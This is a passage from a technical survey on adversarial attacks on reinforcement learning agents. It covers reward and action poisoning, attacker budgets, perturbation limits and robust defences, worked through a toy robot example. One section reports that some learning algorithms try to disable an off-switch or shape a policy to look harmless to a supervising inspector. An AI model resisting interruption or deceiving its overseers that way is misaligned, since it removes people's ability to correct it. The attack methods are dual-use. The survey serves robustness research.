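Each change is just large enough to put one action's table entry above or below the entries for the other actions in the same state. Suppose the robot's table is all zeros, the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot tries staying at the bench. To lower that entry to −0.1, the attacker must deliver a reward of −0.2, since 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The true reward is 1, so δ is −1.2. A lower learning rate requires a larger change, which is why Δ₄ depends on the learning rate.

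On the five-state chain, this attack with Δ = 1 left the learner off target for about 30 steps out of 100,000, compared with 9,430 for the Δ₃ attack with Δ = 0.2. The adaptive attacker had a larger limit, but larger limits barely helped the non-adaptive attacks. When both kinds of attack used Δ = 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states, the best non-adaptive attack's time grew exponentially with chain length, while the adaptive attacks' time grew linearly. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks had no advantage. The proof of polynomial time also requires the number of target states to grow no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

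An attacker who can't see the learner's value table can still benefit from attacking often. In the grid experiments of Majadas and colleagues, flipping the reward every time the learner reached a goal ruined its policy with the fewest false rewards. When the attacker flipped rewards only occasionally, the unaltered rewards in between undid some of the damage.

### Which problems resist reward poisoning?

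Attacks that fall between Zhang's thresholds are guaranteed neither to fail nor to succeed. For linear MDPs with fixed-length episodes, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* replaces the thresholds with a single test. A problem is attackable if, for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, some attacker can make it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using a total change to the rewards that also grows more slowly than T.

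With the true rewards written as r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩, the attacker looks for false weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin m. The test is a convex quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

maximise m, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + m for every other action a, in every state that the target policy reaches
- ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ†⟩ = ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ⟩ in the same states
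- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

where Q† contains the action values under the false rewards and d is the number of features. Each step of the episode has its own weights. The second condition leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies. By Theorem 4.2, the problem is attackable exactly when the largest margin, m∗, is greater than 0. Otherwise, enforcing the target costs an amount proportional to T, even against a standard learner with no special protection.

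The robot fails this robustness test if each pair of place and action has its own feature. The earlier false rewards of −0.1 satisfy all the conditions with a margin of 0.1, so m∗ is at least 0.1.

Shared features can protect a learner because changing one reward also changes others. Suppose, in a variant, that the robot earns 1 for every step that ends at the bench, and the features record only where a step ends. The attacker wants the robot to stay wherever it starts, whether at the bench or in the corridor. It must leave the reward for staying at the bench at 1 and the reward for staying in the corridor at 0. Those two values also fix the rewards for both moves, so the attacker can change nothing, and the robot learns to walk to the bench. With a separate feature for each action and no limit on the weights, the attacker could lower the reward for walking there until the robot learned to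 stay put.

The paper describes Zhang's Δ₃ result as a special case, with m∗ = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). That formula gives the margin of Zhang's attack, which isn't always the largest possible. For the robot, the formula gives a negative margin for any Δ below 1.805, but an attacker can succeed with changes of 1.1 while leaving the target actions alone.

To try the test on nonlinear tasks, the researchers trained a network to find linear features for three simulated control problems. Training is partly random, so the same task sometimes yielded an attackable version and sometimes a robust one. They collected 100 versions of each kind per task and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. In HalfCheetah, for example, the attack aimed to make the runner go backwards.

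| Task | Versions predicted attackable: attack reached its goal | Versions predicted robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but they concern the learned features and guarantee nothing about the original task. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the environment. The paper gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't, and the total amount of tampering it needs grows like T^(3/4), under further conditions on the learner and the states it visits.

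### Poisoned actions

An attacker who controls only the actions can make the environment carry out a different action from the one the learner chose, and the learner will credit the result to its own choice. The attacker can't make up a reward. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, asked when this kind of control is enough to teach a target policy. They measure the attack by the number of actions replaced.

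Their attack leaves target actions alone. When the learner chooses anything else, the attacker carries out the worst available action with probability q and the target action otherwise. (Liu and Lai write α for q, but it is not the share of control from the previous section.) Here "worst" means the action with the lowest value Q_π†(s, b) if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Every deviation then appears to be worth

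(1 − q) V_π†(s) + q min_b Q_π†(s, b)

compared with V_π†(s) for the target action. The target looks better by q times the gap between its own value and that of the worst action. An attacker who knows the environment should set q = 1 to make this margin as large as possible. The number of replaced actions is at most the learner's regret divided by the smallest such margin, for the same reason as with false rewards.

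An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to find the worst actions by trying them. Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack sets q = 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, and keeps a cautious lower estimate of each action's value. When the learner deviates from the target policy, the attack usually substitutes the target action, which gives it enough experience of that policy to estimate those values. In simulations with ten states and five actions, the number of actions it changed grew only logarithmically with time against three efficient learners, and it did almost as well as an attacker who knew the environment.

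The attack requires a positive gap in every state, so the target action must never be the worst one available. The robot's target policy fails this condition in both places. The policy earns 0 and no action earns less, so the attacker cannot replace a deviation with anything worse. If the attacker replaces every deviation with the target action, both actions appear to be worth 0 everywhere. The robot then does no useful work, but it has no reason to prefer the target action, so the attacker has to keep replacing its actions.

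With only two actions, the condition requires the target action to be better than the only alternative in every state, so the target policy must already be optimal. This kind of attack therefore can't teach the robot any policy that it wouldn't learn by itself. But suppose the robot had a third action, ramming the wall, which leaves it in the same place with a reward of −1. An attacker could then teach it to leave the bench and stay in the corridor by making it ram the wall whenever it deviates.

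Liu and Lai also describe an exchange attack, which swaps the target action with the optimal one and doesn't need this condition. Since the robot has only two actions, each choice produces the other action. When the robot chooses "move" at the bench, the motors keep it there, and it receives a reward of 1. It learns the target policy, but the attacker has to intervene at nearly every step, and the robot still earns its full 10. The attack harms the robot only if the attacker withdraws after the robot has stopped learning, because the robot's choices then take effect and it earns nothing.

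### Altering rewards and actions together

Real systems may reject rewards outside a known range. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this restriction makes the attacker's task much harder. In their setting, altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as the true rewards do, and the attacker may interfere only when the learner deviates from the target.

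Their counterexample closely resembles the robot problem. It has two places, and the learner can stay or move at each of the two steps in an episode. Staying earns 0.25 in the first place and 0.6 in the second, and moving earns 1 from either. The attacker wants the learner always to stay, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the first place. If the learner moves and then stays, the attacker can reduce the reward for moving to 0 but can't lower the 0.6 that follows, because staying is a target action. Reward poisoning therefore fails, because moving and then staying earns at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from always staying.

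Action poisoning fails in the same example. The attacker can block the move, but the learner then stays twice and earns 0.5, the same as under the target policy, so it has no reason to prefer the target. This doesn't contradict Liu and Lai's positive result, because staying is already the worst action in the first state, which violates their condition.

For this counterexample, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* reports a margin m∗ of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which depends on keeping rewards between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, and with a separate feature for each pair of place and action, the program's limit on the weights would allow a reward of −1 for moving, and the attack would succeed.

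An attacker who controls both rewards and actions can respond to each deviation by carrying out the target action instead and reporting a reward of 0. The deviation then leads to the same next state as the target action but appears to earn less, so it is worse both immediately and in the long run. In the counterexample, moving from the first place now earns 0 + 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, and the total corruption grows like √T. In general, no attack can succeed with slower growth than this, because a learner designed to tolerate corruption can then keep its regret small.

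The combined attack works only if every target action has a mean reward above 0, because that reward is the margin by which the target wins. The robot's target actions earn 0, so this attack also ends in a tie. If they earned 0.1, the attack would succeed, but so would setting the rewards for deviations to 0 without altering the actions.

| Attack on the robot | Does it teach the target policy? | When the attacker pays | Robot's real value from the bench |
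|---|---|---|---|
| Change every reward by slightly more than 0.5 | Yes | At every step | 0 |
| Lower only non-target rewards, to below 0 | Yes | When the robot deviates | 0 |
| The same, but with no reward below 0 | No, a tie | When the robot deviates | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| Replace non-target actions | No, a tie | When the robot deviates | 0 |
| Exchange the two actions | Yes | At every step | 10 |
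| Replace non-target actions and report 0 | No, a tie | When the robot deviates | 0 |

The real values are those after the robot has finished learning, with the attack still running and exploration ignored. The first attack still works under the bound on rewards, because it can leave the reward for moving from the corridor at 0 and keep every other altered reward between 0 and 1. The impossibility result for rewards therefore also depends on the rule against interfering with target actions, which is meant to keep the attack's cost low.

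Rangi and colleagues prove that false rewards alone can teach any target policy if rewards are unbounded, and the total amount of tampering again grows like √T. An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities makes each deviation look so bad that no later reward could make up for it. In a ten-step episode, staying at the bench on the first step would earn about −9.1, even with good estimates of the rewards and a margin of 0.1. An attacker who knew the environment could use −0.1. The false rewards are much larger without that knowledge, but the attacker doesn't have to learn how the states are connected.

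### Corrupted rewards without an attacker

Rewards can also be wrong because of a fault. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds to the MDP a corruption function that maps the true reward in each state to the one the agent observes. In one of its examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In another, a program trained on a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

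A poisoner has to intervene when the victim takes particular actions, but a corrupted reward sensor can mislead a learner without any attacker. A learner that maximises its observed reward seeks out the states where the sensor reads too high. For example, a house robot whose sensor reads too high in the shower learns to stand there.

Without some assumption about the fault, the agent can't solve this problem. Suppose our robot observes a reward of 1 for staying at the bench and 0 otherwise. The sensor may be accurate, or it may invert every reward, so that staying at the bench actually earns 0 and anything else earns 1. The robot's observations are identical in both cases. Over 100 steps, a robot that earns G in the first case earns 100 − G in the second, so no policy can guarantee more than 50. Everitt and colleagues' "No Free Lunch" theorem generalises this argument. If every combination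 of true rewards and corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Zhang's Δ₁ avoids this result by limiting each change to Δ. Everitt and colleagues reject a similar limit because in their examples the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or small. They assume instead that some states are known to be safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even then, agents that reason about possible corruption can do almost as badly as the worst policy. They propose giving the agent other sources of information about the true reward and making its choices partly random.

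### Learners that know which action was carried out

Supervisors and broken motors can also change an agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes such cases with a modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an added function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The PR-MDP from the previous section is the special case P_A = (1 − α)π + αν. The general form also covers a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

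Unlike Liu and Lai's learners, theirs credit each reward and next state to the action that the environment carried out, even if the agent chose a different one. If a hijacked motor drives the robot away from the bench, the robot updates its entry for "move", and that entry remains correct. Q-learning therefore converges to the same values as it would if no actions were modified (Proposition 2). A log of what the motors did would protect the robot from learning false values for its actions, as long as it still sees the result of each action often enough. An attacker who always blocks "stay" at the bench can prevent the robot from learning what staying there is worth.

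Learning algorithms that give the same answer in an ordinary MDP can disagree here. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives:

| Objective | Next action assumed in the update | Response to modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward directly, as evolution strategies do | None | Finds the best policy given the modifications |
| Q-learning | The best one | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, "virtual" version | One drawn from the agent's policy | Ignores them |
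| Sarsa, "empirical" version | The one carried out | Allows for later modifications but not the current one |

Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates its table using the value of the next action it takes instead of the value of the best one. Earlier researchers suspected that algorithms that evaluate their own current policy, as Sarsa does, adapt to modifications, while other algorithms ignore them. The virtual version of Sarsa is a counterexample, because it evaluates its own policy but ignores modifications. The equations for the empirical version don't always have a solution.

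If an attacker takes over the motors one time in ten, the bench at the top of the staircase is worth less than the ordinary bench. A Q-learner still values the staircase bench at 11 and prefers it, whereas an agent that maximises total reward directly would choose the ordinary bench.

Whether it is good for an agent to ignore modifications depends on who makes them. If a supervisor sometimes interrupts the agent, an algorithm that takes this into account has an incentive to avoid the interruptions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that the empirical version of Sarsa tries to disable the off-switch because it accounts for how interruptions affect its later actions. Direct reward maximisation allows both this strategy and a second one that Langlois and Everitt distinguish from it, in which the agent shapes its policy to get past the supervisor, for instance by making the policy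 look harmless on inspection.

Their diagram has an arrow from the modification to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees each modification before it acts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram so that the agent's decision depends only on the state. A Q-learning agent has no incentive to resist a supervisor in either way, but for the same reason it doesn't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

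## How are the limits on an attacker written down?

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can report any state at any time can make a problem trivial, so models of attacks restrict what the attacker may do. A restriction can reflect which values the attacker is able to substitute for the true one (feasibility), which changes would go unnoticed (stealth), or how much the attacker can alter in total.

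The robot's sensor has only two readings, so an attacker can't make it give a third, such as "kitchen". A false "corridor" reading is possible, but a robot that remembers staying at the bench one step earlier would notice the error. An attacker who can send false readings unnoticed may still have to stop after five, perhaps because its transmitter runs on a battery.

McMahan and colleagues use one feasible set to exclude both substitute values that are physically impossible and those that would risk detection. The reason for excluding a value doesn't affect the calculation of the best attack, but it matters to a defender, because better monitoring reduces the number of changes that can go undetected but doesn't make any of them physically impossible. A limit on cost can't be written as a set B(x), because it depends on what the attacker did at earlier steps.

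### The common forms

| Limit | Written as | What the attacker has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball around each observation | ‖s† − s‖ ≤ ε | Nothing |
| Probability of control over actions | α at each step | Nothing |
| Bound on each reward change | r† within Δ of r | Nothing |
| Number of altered steps | At most k | How many alterations are left |
| Total over an episode or a training run | Sum of all costs at most C | How much of the total is left |
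| Link between successive steps | This change close to the last one | The last change |

A norm measures the size of a change to a list of numbers, and a norm ball contains everything within a distance ε of the true value. The choice of norm affects what ε means. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.001. Under the maximum norm, which is the largest single change, the attack has size 0.001. Under the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, it has size 0.084, so a Euclidean ball large enough to allow this attack would also allow the attacker to change one pixel by 0.084 instead.

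The limits ε, α and Δ apply separately to each step, so the attacker can use them in full at every step of the attack. A limit on the number of altered steps lets the attacker choose which steps to alter, and this choice makes the attack more effective. With a takeover probability of 0.5, the robot's value from the bench is still 2.75. An attacker who may alter every second step can reduce it to 0 by falsifying each reading at the bench and letting the robot walk back in between. Even an attacker limited to one step in three can reduce it to about 3.0, nearly as low as the attacker who gets control at random half the time.

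### Counting the alterations

The meta-MDP can express a limit of k false readings if the attacker's state includes a counter b of the false readings it has left. Each false reading lowers b by one, and when b reaches 0, the feasible set contains only the true value.

Let V_b be the robot's value when it follows its usual policy and the attacker has b false readings left. In each place, the attacker chooses the smaller of two numbers, one for leaving the reading alone and one for falsifying it:

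V_b(bench) = min { 1 + 0.9 V_b(bench), 0.9 V_(b−1)(corridor) }

V_b(corridor) = min { 0.9 V_b(bench), 0.9 V_(b−1)(corridor) }

When the attacker has no false readings left, the values are the usual 10 and 9. Each row of the following table comes from the one above it.

| False readings left | Value from the bench | Value from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 6.561 | 5.905 |
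| 3 | 5.314 | 4.783 |

Each false reading at the bench multiplies the value by 0.81, because it sends the robot away and makes it walk back, which delays all its later rewards by two steps (0.9² = 0.81). A false reading in the corridor delays them by only one step. If the robot is in the corridor and the attacker has one false reading left, using it immediately reduces the value to 8.1, but waiting until the robot is at the bench reduces it to 7.29. Once the robot is at the bench, the attacker has no reason to wait, because the robot would collect another reward in the meantime.

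The counter makes the attacker's problem k + 1 times as large. With a budget of five alterations, the robot's full meta-MDP grows from 30 meta-states to 180, which is still small enough to solve easily.

Robust MDPs have a similar limit. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) bounds the number of states whose rewards or transition probabilities may deviate from their expected values, because a planner who prepares for deviations everywhere becomes too cautious. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes how to rewrite an adaptive version of this model as a perfect-information game between the decision maker and the adversary. But a limit on the number of states can be much looser than a limit on the number of steps if the agent keeps returning to the same states. For example, one permanently broken bench is enough to stop the robot from ever earning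 a reward.

### Why real-valued totals are harder

A count treats all alterations alike, but a large false reading may attract more attention than a small one. The attacker then has a total budget B and pays a different cost c for each alteration. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study decision problems in which the running total must never exceed the budget:

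P( c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t ) = 1

The main example is a car that must not run out of fuel, but the same mathematics applies to the attacker in a meta-MDP, who is also an ordinary decision maker. The condition must hold at every step and for the final total, because costs can be negative. For example, the car can refuel, and an attacker might be able to wait for suspicion to die down.

A limit on the average total is much weaker than an anytime constraint. An attacker who may alter an average of one reading per run could alter 1,000 readings in one run in 1,000 and none in the others. McMahan and Zhu show that policies designed for average limits can break an anytime constraint by any amount.

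Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because it includes as a special case the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

| Opportunity | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

The first opportunity does the most damage per unit of budget, but taking it leaves too little budget for either of the others. Skipping it and taking the other two does 10 points of damage instead of 7. With three opportunities the attacker can check every combination, but each further opportunity doubles the number of combinations.

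The attacker can still include the remaining budget in its state, but it may have to store many different totals. McMahan and Zhu call the number of different totals the cost diversity. If every alteration costs 1, the totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k. If 15 opportunities cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has its own total, and there are 32,768 of them. The running time of their exact method grows in proportion to the cost diversity. The method remains efficient when each cost can be written in a few binary digits, since many combinations then share a total.

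For other costs, the attacker can round each one down to a multiple of some small unit and store the rounded total. The resulting attack is at least as damaging as the best one within the budget, but may overspend slightly. To stay within the budget, the attacker can plan with a slightly smaller one, though even a small reduction sometimes makes the best attack much weaker. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took around a minute for 15 steps, while rounding with a 10% tolerance handled 100 steps in two seconds.

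With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them can be NP-hard. An attacker always has such a policy if leaving every value unchanged uses none of its budgets.

### Limits that link successive steps

A norm ball allows the largest possible error to the left at one step and the largest possible error to the right at the next. Real disturbances rarely behave like this. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which doesn't turn from a gale in one direction to a gale in the opposite one between two time steps. They add a second limit on how fast the change p may itself change:

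‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The same two limits can be used for observations and continuous actions. With ε = 1 and ε̄ = 0.2, an attacker making the largest allowed change in one direction needs ten steps to reach the largest change in the opposite direction. Two changes of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so ε̄ has no effect once it exceeds 2ε. In the meta-MDP, the attacker's state must include its last change, much as it includes a counter when the number of alterations is limited.

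In tests with five simulated bodies, Liang and colleagues set ε̄ to about a fifth of ε and trained attackers under both limits. Some agents built to withstand ordinary norm-ball attacks did badly. One kept its balance under the ordinary attack but tended to fall to one side under the coupled one. An attacker trained with ε̄ = 0.02 worked well against this agent, and attackers with a larger ε̄ did less damage.

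The last result can't hold for the best possible attacks, because an attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less. It must come from the training, where the tighter limit left fewer attacks to search through and ruled out much of the useless back-and-forth. An agent's scores against a trained norm-ball attacker may therefore overstate its robustness, even to attacks within the norm ball.

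### The total corruption of a learner's data

When the victim is still learning, a limit can cover the whole training run. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary who may replace the rewards R and transition probabilities P with others, Rₜ and Pₜ, in each episode t. They measure the corruption of an episode by how far it can shift the result of looking one step ahead:

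cₜ = H × max | R(s, a) − Rₜ(s, a) + Σₛ′ [ P(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′) |

Each episode has H steps. The maximum is over all states, all actions and all functions V that give each state a value between 0 and 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1/H, so an episode's total reward is at most 1. The total corruption over T episodes is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T.

For ten-step episodes, the robot's reward at the bench becomes 0.1 per step. An attacker who erases that reward for an episode changes the one-step result by 0.1, so c = 10 × 0.1 = 1. An attacker who makes "stay" at the bench work like "move" also changes the next state. If V is 1 at the bench and 0 in the corridor, the one-step result changes by 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so c = 10 × 1.1 = 11. When the robot starts at the bench, both attacks reduce the usual policy's apparent total from 1 to 0. The corruption level is an upper limit on such effects and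 can be much larger than they are.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order

min { 1/gap, √T } + C

ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Regret here refers to the uncorrupted environment, and the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second best. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, so a total corruption of 1,000 adds about as much regret as ordinary learning does. An earlier bound of (1 + C)√T + C² would give about two million in that case, which says nothing, since the learner can't lose more than one unit per episode.

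The algorithm doesn't need C as an input. It runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption. Learners designed for more corruption are safer but slower, so the algorithm has to find out which one suits the data.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, give the current regret bound in this line of work as √K + C^L + C^P for K episodes, where C^L is the corruption of losses (negative rewards) and C^P is the corruption of transitions. A lower bound matches it, so no algorithm can do better in general. They also point out that an attacker who controls a single state in every episode produces corruption proportional to K, so the bound allows the learner to lose a fixed amount per episode indefinitely.

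Their own model limits where the attacker can act instead of how much it can change. Out of the H steps in an episode, Λ fixed ones have arbitrary transitions and the others behave normally. With S states and A actions, the regret is of order

√( H² K S^(2Λ+1) A^(Λ+1) )

so it grows only like √K, however extreme the attacks at the vulnerable steps are. But each additional vulnerable step multiplies the bound by S√A. That is 2.8 for the robot and 316 for a problem with 100 states and 10 actions. This version also requires the learner to know which steps are vulnerable. Without that knowledge, the regret grows like K^(2/3).

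Some papers define C differently. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) adds up the changes to the losses only for the states and actions that the learner visits. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret of order U + √(UC), plus smaller terms, where U grows like log²(T) divided by the smallest gap. This is well below C when C is much larger than U, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound of order C, because bounds of this form can use a different definition of regret, as Wei and colleagues note about an earlier example.

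In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), C is the number of human preference labels that the attacker flips. The learner is judged on the worst fraction of its outcomes, and the regret due to corruption grows like C divided by that fraction. If only the worst tenth counts, each flipped label can do ten times as much harm as it would to a learner judged on its average outcome. The learner must know an upper limit on C in advance.

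### Attacks outside the norm ball

The norm ball is supposed to keep a false image so close to the true one that nobody notices the change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it allows some changes that are easy to notice and excludes others that are not. In a driving simulator, changing each pixel by up to 15/255 produced obvious noise but left the pedestrians at a crossing in place. An attacker who wants the car to drive on would rather remove the pedestrians, but a clean picture of an empty crossing lies far outside any small norm ball.

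Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. The attacker trains it on ordinary runs of the environment and steers it towards images that make the victim choose a harmful action. Five definitions replace the norm ball:

- A valid state is one that some policy can reach.
- A realistic state lies within a small distance of a valid one.
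- A false state changes the meaning if the nearest valid state differs from the true state.
- It is aligned with the history if it could have followed from what the victim has recently observed.
- A sequence of observations is faithful if its total distance from the true states is small.

One version of the attack deletes the pedestrians but leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The other shows the car an imaginary run in which it has already passed the crossing. The second is consistent with the car's earlier observations but not with its actual position.

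A small version of this second attack works on the robot. Suppose the robot checks each reading against its last reading and action. If it starts at the bench and the attacker falsifies the first reading, the robot moves to the corridor and expects to see the bench. To pass the check, the attacker has to report "bench", so the robot stays in the corridor, expects "bench" again and never earns anything. An attacker who arrives one step later can do nothing, because after a true reading the robot can always predict the next one. The robot could still use its rewards to detect an attack that starts at the first reading, but the definition of history leaves rewards out.

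SHIFT lowered victims' rewards by more than 50% in various environments, including for victims with the strongest available defences. The attacker must know the true state in real time, the victim's policy and its defences, and must have a clean copy of the environment. It also can't check exactly whether an image meets the definitions, since nobody can list all valid images, so a second network estimates realism by how well it can reconstruct the image. Faithfulness is itself a limit on distance, summed over several steps, so a norm still limits the attack when victims have some independent knowledge of their true state.

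For data other than images, written rules can define which inputs are possible. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacks an agent that chooses which questions to ask a patient and then predicts whether the patient will die within four years. False answers must lie in a norm ball and satisfy 247 clinical rules. For example, a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50. If a change breaks a rule, the program moves the answers to a nearby set that doesn't.

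On average over seven values of ε, the six attack methods reversed 33% to 65% of correct predictions. These averages include very large changes, since the answers are on a scale from −1 to 1 and the largest ε, 2.0, allows any answer to become any other. At the smallest ε, 0.1, the success rates were still 18% to 37%. Liu also reports a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible samples, but this means that 41 of 42 combinations of method and ε passed an initial check, not that a doctor would believe 97.6% of the false patients.

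The rules are open to question. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude many real patients. Another requires certain answers to have the expected correlation, but correlation is a property of a group of patients, not a single patient. A change that satisfies the rules also isn't necessarily stealthy. Liu notes that anyone who meets the patient would notice a recorded age of 60 instead of 20, though an online system might not.

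### Attacks that keep the task solvable

A limit can also apply to an attack's consequences instead of its size. Schott and colleagues (2026) propose this for attackers used in training, and give the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, an agent can recover from almost any false observation or unexpected movement, but on the bridge a much smaller disturbance makes the crossing impossible. A single size limit ε therefore makes the attacker either too weak in open country or too strong on the bridge.

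A reward-preserving attack must leave a share β of what is at stake within reach. (Schott and colleagues write α, but it has nothing to do with control over actions.) For every state and action,

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + β [ Q∗(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where Q∗ is the best value without an attack, Q_worst the best value under the strongest attack in the permitted set, and Q_attack the best value under the attack in question. If the strongest attack controls the robot's motors completely, Q_worst is 0. With β = 0.3, the attack must then leave at least 3 of the 10 for staying at the bench, and likewise 30% of every other action value. Working through the equations for occasional takeovers shows that the attacker may have a takeover probability of up to about 0.45.

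All three values assume a victim that has adapted to the attack. If an attacker swaps all the robot's readings, the usual policy earns nothing, but a robot that knows about the swap can reverse its responses and still earn 10. By this definition, the attack preserves all the reward. The condition guarantees that the victim can still learn a good policy, but it doesn't limit the harm to a victim that hasn't learned one yet.

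Nobody can compute these values exactly in a large problem, so a network learns to estimate how much reward the victim could still earn in each situation under an attack of a given size, and the trainer uses these estimates to choose the size. This condition suits an adversary used for training, but it doesn't model a real attacker, who has no reason to keep the victim's task solvable.

### Comparing ε, α and Δ

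The number ε is in the units of whatever the sensor measures, such as distance or brightness, Δ is in units of reward, and α is a unitless probability. Multiplying all of the robot's rewards by ten does not change the task, but an attacker then needs a Δ ten times as large for the same effect, while the same ε and α are enough. It is therefore meaningless to say that an agent is more robust to observation attacks than to reward attacks without specifying which ε is compared with which Δ.

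Limits on the same surface are easier to compare. If one feasible set contains another, the best attack within the larger set does at least as much damage, even if the sets are defined by different norms or rules. Often, though, neither set contains the other. For example, SHIFT's picture of an empty crossing is realistic but outside the norm ball, while the noisy picture inside the ball isn't realistic.

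Attacks on different parts of the process can also sometimes be measured on the same scale. When the victim's policy is fixed, false observations and hijacked actions both change the distribution of the actions carried out, and Zhang's bound on lost reward uses the size of that change. The total corruption level measures altered rewards and altered transitions by their effect on a one-step lookahead. It does not cover false observations, because the learner in that model always receives the true state.

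The remaining comparison is of the damage, for one task and one victim. To add ε to the robot example, suppose the robot's sensor measures its distance from the bench, the corridor is 4 metres from the bench, and the robot treats any reading below 2 metres as "bench".

| Limit on the attacker | Robot's value from the bench |
|---|---|
| k false readings | 10 × 0.81ᵏ |
| Takeover probability α | 10 (1 − α)(1 − 0.9α) |
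| Observation error ε | 10 below 2 metres, 0 above |
| Reward change Δ, while the robot is learning | 10 below 0.5, as low as 0 above |

One false reading does as much damage as a permanent takeover probability of about 0.105. No value of ε or Δ does the same damage, because those two limits allow either no damage or complete loss. The robot would appear perfectly robust in an experiment that tested only ε = 1.9 metres, and helpless in one that tested only 2.1 metres.

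## Can an agent be defended against every kind of attack at once?

A robot that always stays at the bench is immune to false readings, but hijacked motors harm it more than a robot that uses its sensor. A designer who expects both attacks has to choose one policy with both in mind. McMahan and colleagues treat this choice as a game covering all four attack surfaces. The game's solution gives the best protection any policy can, but their efficient methods for finding it work only when the attacker can't falsify observations.

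### Committing to a policy before the attack

The victim commits to a policy π, and the attacker replies with whatever attack earns it the most against π, which it can find by solving the meta-MDP. If BR(π) is the set of these best replies, the victim looks for

π∗ ∈ argmax_π min over ν in BR(π) of V_victim(π, ν)

An attacker with a target policy may have several equally good attacks, and the minimum means that the victim assumes it will face the most harmful of them. Game theorists call a game with a leader and a follower a Stackelberg game, and a solution with this pessimistic rule for ties a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

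Preparing for one known attack isn't enough, because the attacker may lie about its method. If it announces that it will swap all the robot's readings, the robot may reverse its responses to compensate, and it will then earn nothing if the attacker leaves the readings unchanged. A policy that solves the game between the agent and the attacker guarantees a minimum value against every attack in the feasible sets, including those not yet invented.

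McMahan and colleagues add a turn for the victim to the meta-MDP to put the game in a form that algorithms can solve. In each time step, the attacker replaces the state and the observation, the victim chooses an action, and the attacker replaces the action and the reward. The attacker sees everything, while the victim sees only the observation that reaches it. The result is a partially observable turn-based stochastic game. Each time step has five turns, so the discount factor for each turn is γ^(1/5).

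If the attacker only wants to do damage, the game is zero-sum. Any Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, then contains an optimal defence (Proposition 4). A victim that learns its defence by playing can't see the alterations, so it has to learn from their effects.

### Why false observations are the hard case

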